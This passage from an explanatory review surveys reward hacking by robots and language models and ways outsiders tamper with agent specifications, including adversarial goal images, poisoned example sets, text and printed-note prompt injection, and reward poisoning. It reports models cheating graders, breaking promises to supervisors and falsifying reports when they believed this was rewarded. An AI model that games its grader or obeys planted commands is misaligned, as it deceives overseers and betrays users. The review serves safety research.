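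The repair removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the program copies the simulator's final state, returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and re-renders the video frames for the same judge. An upper drawer that the agent opened then looks closed. As the table shows, the drawer results with this reward closely matched those with the true completion signal. In the arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69 per cent, they fell to zero and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent.

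Simpler repairs did not work. More cautious training only slowed the increase in wrong-object failures. Giving no reward whenever another object moved also failed, because the robot often nudged the other drawers while opening the right one. The successful repair needs a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also worked better on the real robot. This repair would not help with a mistake that involves only the named object, such as pulling the middle drawer so hard that it breaks.

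### A judge that is satisfied too early

Sometimes training increases the judge's score without producing any successes. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used an off-the-shelf vision-language model to judge a simulated robot that had to fit a nut onto a peg. The judge often reported success while the robot was still carrying the nut. The reward rose during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of the five runs.

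Their repair, published in June 2026, uses a few demonstrations to rewrite the instruction before training. The program cuts each demonstration into clips that end at different moments, with labels for whether the task was complete by then. A second model looks at the judge's mistakes and suggests a more precise instruction, and the program keeps the new version if it improves

share of unfinished clips correctly rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips correctly accepted

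Because the weight is small, wrongly rewarding an unfinished attempt lowers the score far more than missing a success. An instruction that made the judge reject everything would still score 1 out of a possible 1.01, so the researchers repeated the search from several starting points and kept the best result.

Rewriting the instruction using three demonstrations of putting a can in a bin cut the share of unfinished clips that the judge accepted from 26 per cent to zero, but it also cut the share of finished clips that the judge recognised from 100 per cent to 69. These figures come from the same clips that guided the rewriting, so the judge may do worse on new attempts. The training results are stronger evidence. A real robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well with the rewritten instruction as with a hand-made success signal, and its success rate was about 20 per cent higher than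 with the original instruction.

Some of the new instructions were odd, such as one that called a blue stick red, apparently because the judge identified it as red in the images. An instruction tuned this way describes what a particular model recognises, so it might not work with another judge or a different camera. The method also has no examples of the mistake that *CriticHack* found, because a successful demonstration never shows the robot opening the wrong drawer, however early the clip ends.

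### Can a hand-written reward be impossible to exploit?

A hand-written reward doesn't misread images, but it can omit things that matter. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is safe. They compare the true reward with a *proxy*, the reward the agent actually receives. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

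J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. In other words, switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If there is no such pair of policies, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising its return can never lower the true return.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms causes such a reversal, so leaving out the kitchen seems safe.

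The proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day is worth 1 point a day to the owner but scores nothing on the proxy. A robot that rolls a die each day and cleans the whole house only when it gets a six is worth an average of 0.5 points a day to the owner but averages 0.33 on the proxy, so the worse robot scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats every policy as equally good. Limiting the agent to policies that score well on the proxy, or to ones that are almost free of randomness, doesn't help. But if the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from, useful unhackable proxies always exist. The proofs cover environments with a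 finite number of states and actions.

A reward for opening the drawer is therefore hackable with respect to everything else the user cares about in the kitchen. But the definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the two policies that make it so. In the cleaning example, the harmful switch starts from a robot that earns nothing, and training would be unlikely to stay there. Hackability means that optimisation could go wrong, but the theorem doesn't show how likely that is. In a 2022 study that Skalse and colleagues cite, Pan and colleagues built imperfect rewards for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

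*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. Under this definition, whether the drawer robot's training counts as reward hacking depends on what the true reward includes. The robot improved when it trained against Robometer if only successes count, but it became slightly worse if opening the wrong drawer cancels out a success, because wrong openings rose by 10.9 points and successes by only 10.2.

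### Language models and their graders

The programs that check a language model's code or answers are also hand-written rewards, and models exploit them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the independent evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

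Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, as evidence that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can also increase misaligned behaviour in situations unlike those in training. One explanation is that the model learns to seek the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this more general tendency, which they call *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows their intentions.

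To separate the two, the researchers made copies of a model and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

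The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it thought would be rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

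The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly chose the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers. This trend was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others. When the conflict was between users and developers, the models' choices changed little.

Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests showed the tendency too. The researchers tested two such models, supplied by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and measured how much more often each used a coding style when the grader supposedly preferred it. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the difference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned the models' ways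 of cheating, so a narrow habit is unlikely to explain the change.

The evidence that training increases reward-seeking comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the invented documents could have affected the models in other ways. But the results suggest that reward-seeking would be harder to fix than the robot's preference for brass handles. A designer can move the brass handle to another drawer, but every training case has a grader, and a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on all of them.

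### When only the picture is right

An agent judged on images could produce the right image without achieving the outcome the user wants. For example, if a user wants a spoon put away, a robot could match photographs of an empty counter and a closed drawer by sweeping the spoon behind the cabinet, which is less work than putting it in the drawer. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system exploiting the same flaw by holding a printed photograph of a sandwich up to its camera.

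Both cases are thought experiments. Skalse and colleagues mention a real case from 2017, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object fooled the reward model by placing itself between the object and the camera. But that reward came from a learned model rather than from a comparison with example images. The Minecraft agent that backed away from the ore until its view matched the goal photograph is closer to the thought experiments, although it had learned by imitation, without any reward for matching.

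Exploitation of success classifiers is well documented, as with the simulated arm that earned a success probability of 1.0 without moving its object to the marker. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, describes the same problem. According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, a classifier that stays fixed during training, unlike the one in VICE, is safe only if its examples of failure cover every state the robot could reach. A classifier updated during training can work well. In an example from *Learning Rewards*, a Stanford lecture, a robot that imitated 50 demonstrations succeeded 26 per cent of the time, while one that used their final states as success examples for such a classifier reached 62 per cent.

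*PAKT* uses fixed classifiers, trained for each assembly task on about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure. The designers chose failures that include near misses, such as memory modules that are only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot. These examples make the classifiers less likely to mistake failure for success, but only for the kinds of mistake that the designers thought to include.

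Agents that plan towards a goal image can also exploit errors in their own predictions. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied planners that repeatedly refine a sequence of actions until its predicted result resembles the goal image. In one task, an agent had to get through a door into another room. The plans worked 56 per cent of the time after 11 rounds of refinement, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, although the predicted result kept getting closer to the goal. Some of the final plans left the agent on the wrong side of the wall.

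The researchers tested 13 combinations of prediction model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent. The predicted distance to the goal was about as small for the failed plans as for the successful ones, so it could not be used to identify the failures.

Their repair uses a small network to estimate the total movement needed to get from each predicted state to the next. The planner penalises plans whose movements differ from these estimates. This raised success on the door task from 39 to 76 per cent and added at most about 3 per cent to planning time in the cases they measured. Robots usually observe their surroundings again and replan after a few actions, which can correct some bad predictions. The repair still helped when the robot replanned, raising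 success on a cube task from 70 to 81 per cent.

In these failures, the real outcome usually wouldn't have matched the goal image, so a better prediction could have exposed the mistake. Min and colleagues found a task where better predictions would not have helped. They ran 300 candidate plans from each of 64 starting points in a simulator and measured the distance between the encodings of each real final image and the goal image. For pushing a T-shaped block, using real images instead of predicted ones raised the rank correlation between this distance and the block's actual error from 0.19 to 0.63. The correlation stayed near zero for moving a cube, and none of the five kinds of model they tested did much better. The candidates were plans that one planner already favoured, which may have made them harder to tell apart. Still, even if a planner predicted the final image perfectly, these encodings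 might barely help it choose the plan that would leave the cube closest to its target.

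## How can outsiders tamper with each kind of specification?

An outsider can make a robot open the wrong drawer by changing its specification or by adding something that the robot treats as part of it. The same thing can happen without tampering if the robot exploits a flaw in the specification, such as a judge that gives a high score for opening the wrong drawer. How easy tampering is depends on who can write to the channel that carries the specification, when they can do it, and whether anyone would notice.

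### An altered goal image

A visitor who swaps the goal photograph for one of the bottom drawer may be caught, because anyone who looks at it will see the wrong drawer. Bhosikar and colleagues tested an invisible change against LeWorldModel, which plans by comparing encodings of images. In Push-T, the block-pushing task, they changed each pixel value in the goal image by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. They chose the changes so that the encoder's output resembled its output for a scene with the block 17 pixels away, about twice the error that the task allows. They did not change the camera images, the model or the planner.

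| Goal image given to the planner | Success over 300 episodes |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% |
| Random noise of up to 8 levels | 87.7% |
| Chosen changes of up to 4 levels | 32.3% |
| Chosen changes of up to 8 levels | 21.3% |
| Clean picture of the wrong goal | 18.3% |

The invisible change caused most of the damage that openly swapping the picture did. Random noise was harmless because it shifted the encoding by less than 0.5, while misplacing the block takes a shift of 7 to 18. The planner's failures also tended towards the attacker's target. With changes of up to 8 levels, the block ended up nearer to that target than to the real one in 65 per cent of episodes.

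LeWorldModel has a monitor that measures "surprise", the gap between the model's predicted encoding of the next camera image and the encoding of the image that arrives. The monitor can't detect an altered goal image, because the model never predicts the goal image. Altering the live camera images instead cut the success rate to 35.3 per cent. The monitor caught every case in which a single frame was false, but only about half of those in which all the frames were false in a consistent way.

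Success also fell in the three other environments that Bhosikar and colleagues tried, though by less when the robot had to move a cube (from 70 to 53 per cent). The encoder was just as easy to fool in that task, but the cube started close enough to its goal in 73 per cent of episodes.

The attacker in these tests had the encoder's weights, which are public for LeWorldModel, and a simulator that could draw the false scene. The attacker changed digital files, so the results don't show that a printed photograph held up to a camera would work. It is also unknown whether a change designed for one encoder would work on a different, private encoder. The paper suggests defences, such as smoothing the goal image or comparing it with the first camera image, but doesn't test them.

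Earlier work had mostly attacked what the agent observes. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018) showed that a series of barely visible changes to a game's screen could steer a trained policy towards a different goal. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *ReRoGCRL*, turned to goal-conditioned policies for a simulated robot arm, whose goals were coordinates instead of pictures. For one standard algorithm, small changes to the arm's readings of its surroundings cut the return by between 47 and 100 per cent, depending on the task. (The 100 per cent was on a sliding task that the policy could barely do anyway.)

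Changing only the goal usually did less damage than altering the readings. On a reaching task, the return fell from 29.9 to 6.1 with an altered goal and to 1.9 with altered readings. A policy trained by imitation performed almost as well under attack on the same task, so the training method matters as well as the form of the goal. When Yin and colleagues included altered readings in training, the first policy's return under attack recovered to 27.7 on the reaching task, but rose only from 5.4 to 10.8 on a pushing task.

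### One bad picture among many

If an outsider slips a picture of the bottom drawer into a set of 200 success examples, that picture makes up only 0.5 per cent of the set. The learning method determines how much the other examples dilute its effect, and therefore whether the set is safer than a single photograph.

Success classifiers such as VICE, and recursive classification, in effect divide a state's share of the examples by its share of the robot's own data. Suppose the middle drawer is open in 99.5 per cent of the examples and 10 per cent of the robot's data, a ratio of about 10. If the one bad picture makes up the other 0.5 per cent of the examples, and the bottom drawer is open in only 0.05 per cent of the data, its ratio is also 10, so the two drawers look equally good. The error corrects itself if the robot keeps collecting data. Once it opens the bottom drawer often enough for this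 to make up 1 per cent of the data, that drawer's ratio drops to 0.5.

A fitted bell curve gives less protection. If 49 pictures show the drawer open by about 30 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres, adding one picture with the drawer shut raises the standard deviation to about 4.2 centimetres. The robot's penalty for a 1-centimetre error then falls by a factor of about 70, from 2 points to 0.03.

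These are calculations, and there seem to be no published measurements of attacks on sets of success examples. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), attacks on reinforcement learning usually target the rewards, the agent's actions or the way the environment responds to those actions.

### Text that an agent reads as a command

Outsiders can subvert an instruction without changing its text, by planting a command of their own in a web page, email or file that a language-model agent reads while it works. This is called *prompt injection*. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang et al., 2026) separates the agent's input into a trusted part (the user's request and the developer's instructions) and an untrusted part (everything else it reads). The agent may use facts and even guidance from untrusted text, but it should not let that text override the request. But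 both parts reach the model as text, so it has to learn to tell them apart.

Models have become good at rejecting commands that would obviously make them abandon the task. Suppose a user asks a model to write an announcement from planning notes, and someone has added an instruction to the notes. The model will probably ignore an instruction to output a single irrelevant word instead of the announcement. But if the instruction is to give the starting time as 11 a.m. instead of 10, following it still produces what looks like the announcement the user wanted.

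Gong and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on seven language models, with three attempts per task. On language tasks such as question answering, attacks that aimed for a plausible but wrong answer succeeded more often than the unrelated ones for every model, by 9 to 36 percentage points. One model specially trained to resist prompt injection failed against 3.2 per cent of the unrelated attacks and 36.7 per cent of the plausible ones. Users are also less likely to notice the plausible attacks.

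OpenAI reported low failure rates against prompt injection in 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of attacks delivered through the chat and 3.77 per cent of those hidden in content that an agent processes. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which amount to failure rates of 0.01 and 2.87 per cent. But the chat attacks on GPT-5.6 came from GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI had also used to train GPT-5.6 to resist them, so the 0.05 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker with different methods.

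Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can revise the planted text after seeing how the agent responds. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The original planted commands succeeded on at most 4 per cent of tasks. When the attacker had up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate was 31 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 per cent against GPT-5.5 and between 79 and 95 per cent against the other five. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on only 8 per cent of tasks when they aimed to make it change something in an application, but on 41 per cent when they aimed to put a false statement in its answer.

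Repeated attempts help attackers less than simple arithmetic suggests. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten would succeed 86 per cent of the time. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them, so the model must resist some attacks reliably and others hardly at all.

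None of 200 attempts succeeded against the same model in a restricted coding environment. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, found the opposite pattern in other models. None of 140 hand-written attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a browser, but some hand-written attacks succeeded every time when the same models acted as coding agents. A low attack success rate in one setting is therefore poor evidence of a low rate in another.

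How much the user leaves to the agent also affects how often attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted banking tasks into three groups by how open they were. With no defence, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7 per cent of the most open tasks, 23.2 per cent of the middle group and 13.9 per cent of the fully specified ones. An agent that must read a document to learn what to do next has more reason to follow what the document says.

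Defences can make an agent much less useful for ordinary tasks. In *AutoDojo*, a filter that looks for planted commands cut the success rate of fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10 per cent to zero. But it also cut the agent's success rate on tasks with no attack from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent, and attacks adapted to the filter still worked 8.2 per cent of the time.

A more promising approach is to restrict what untrusted text can influence, so that safety doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* describes such a system for groups of agents. No attack succeeded in its main test, and in a separate test its average task success rate was only 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards on individual agents.

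### Notes left where a robot can see them

Outsiders can plant text where a robot's camera will see it. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, put printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They gave photographs of the table to three vision-language models, which chose an object and a basket. The notes redirected GPT-4o in 27.0 per cent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4 per cent and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0 per cent. A note with a friendly greeting never redirected any of the models. These are older models, and the arm didn't move in the tests.

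Notes worked best when they posed as orders from an operator or a safety system, and never worked when they looked like ordinary labels. In 99.9 per cent of the successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its reasoning, so it had usually read the note and treated it as authoritative. GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1 per cent of trials and obeyed it in 76.7 per cent of those, giving an overall success rate of 27 per cent. Qwen mentioned notes less often and obeyed only 20.7 per cent of the ones it mentioned.

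Here, attacks on Gemini succeeded more often when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule than when the operator just named the basket for the fruit. The success rate rose from 21.3 to 41.2 per cent, partly because notes that proposed a different rule began to work. Adding detail to an instruction therefore isn't a dependable defence, although the fully specified banking tasks were safer.

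Samarakoon and colleagues then tried three simple defences. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Told to ignore text in the scene | Second check of the plan | Text masked in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masking text worked perfectly because sorting fruit requires no reading, but a robot that fetches medicine needs to read the label on the bottle. AI systems should also obey some signs that the user never mentioned. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a driving model followed a billboard's instruction to turn right, and in another scene it drove past a "Road Closed" sign. Ignoring all text would have prevented the first mistake, but the model needed to read the sign to avoid the second.

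### Corrupting a reward

A finished policy runs without calculating its reward, so an outsider has to tamper with the reward while the robot is still learning. The outsider can edit the stored formula, interfere with the sensors it relies on, or change the reward values before they reach the learning algorithm. If a sensor reports the bottom drawer's position as the middle drawer's, a formula written to reward opening the middle drawer will reward opening the bottom one.

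Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, studied changes to the reward values. They measure the cost of an attack as

C = Σ |r − r̂|

where r is the true reward at each step, r̂ is the one the agent receives, and the sum covers all of training. An attack is cheap if C grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. This can happen if the attacker leaves the rewards for the desired behaviour alone and changes only the rewards for other behaviour. As the agent adopts the attacker's behaviour, there is less and less to change, so someone who inspects the rewards late in training would find them almost all genuine.

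Whether a cheap attack exists depends on the environment. The attacker needs false rewards for which

Q̂(s, a†) ≥ ε + Q̂(s, a)

in every state s that the attacker's chosen behaviour visits. Here a† is the action the attacker wants, a is any other action, Q̂ is the expected return under the false rewards, and ε has to be above zero. The paper assumes that rewards are weighted sums of certain features of the state and action, and this can make the condition impossible to meet. For example, if the only feature is how far any drawer is open, no choice of weight makes the bottom drawer worth more than the middle one.

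In the experiments, which used three simulated tasks, the attacker tried to make a running robot run backwards, a car climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum stay sideways instead of upright. Where the theory predicted an easy attack, the agent adopted the attacker's behaviour in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. Where it predicted resistance, the attack failed in 88 to 93 per cent. But the predictions applied to learned descriptions of each environment, which varied between training runs. The same task could be vulnerable in one run and resistant in another, so a designer can't conclude that a task is safe just from knowing what it is.

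Outsiders can still tamper with the rewards of agents that keep learning after release. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who can replace the reward in a fraction of the steps. Suppose the middle drawer is worth 1 point and the bottom one 0. If the attacker can report only 0 or 1, they have to corrupt more than half of the rewards to make the bottom drawer look better on average. If they can report anything from −10 to 10, corrupting about 5 per cent is enough. Rejecting rewards outside the possible range is therefore a simple way to make this attack harder.

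### What a person could check

The success rates above come from different attackers with different powers, so they can't rank the forms. The channels themselves are easier to compare.

| Form | What an outsider can change | When | Would a person notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image | The image file | Before the task | A swapped picture, yes; small pixel changes, no |
| Success examples | Any item in the set | Before or during training | Only by checking every item, and perhaps not then |
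| Instruction | Any text the agent reads | During the task | The user's sentence looks normal, and the planted text may be in a file nobody opens |
| Hand-written reward | The code, its sensors or the reward values | During training, or later if the agent still learns | A change to the code, yes; false inputs, often not |

Reward code has an advantage because a reviewer can read all of it and compare it with an approved version. A computer can make the same comparison for a goal image or a set of examples, and would detect even a one-level change to a single pixel, provided the approved copy was clean. This check doesn't help against prompt injection, because the user's sentence arrives unchanged and the agent can't reject all other text as unapproved when its job often involves reading new text. The check also misses false sensor readings, since nobody can approve in advance what a camera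 will see.
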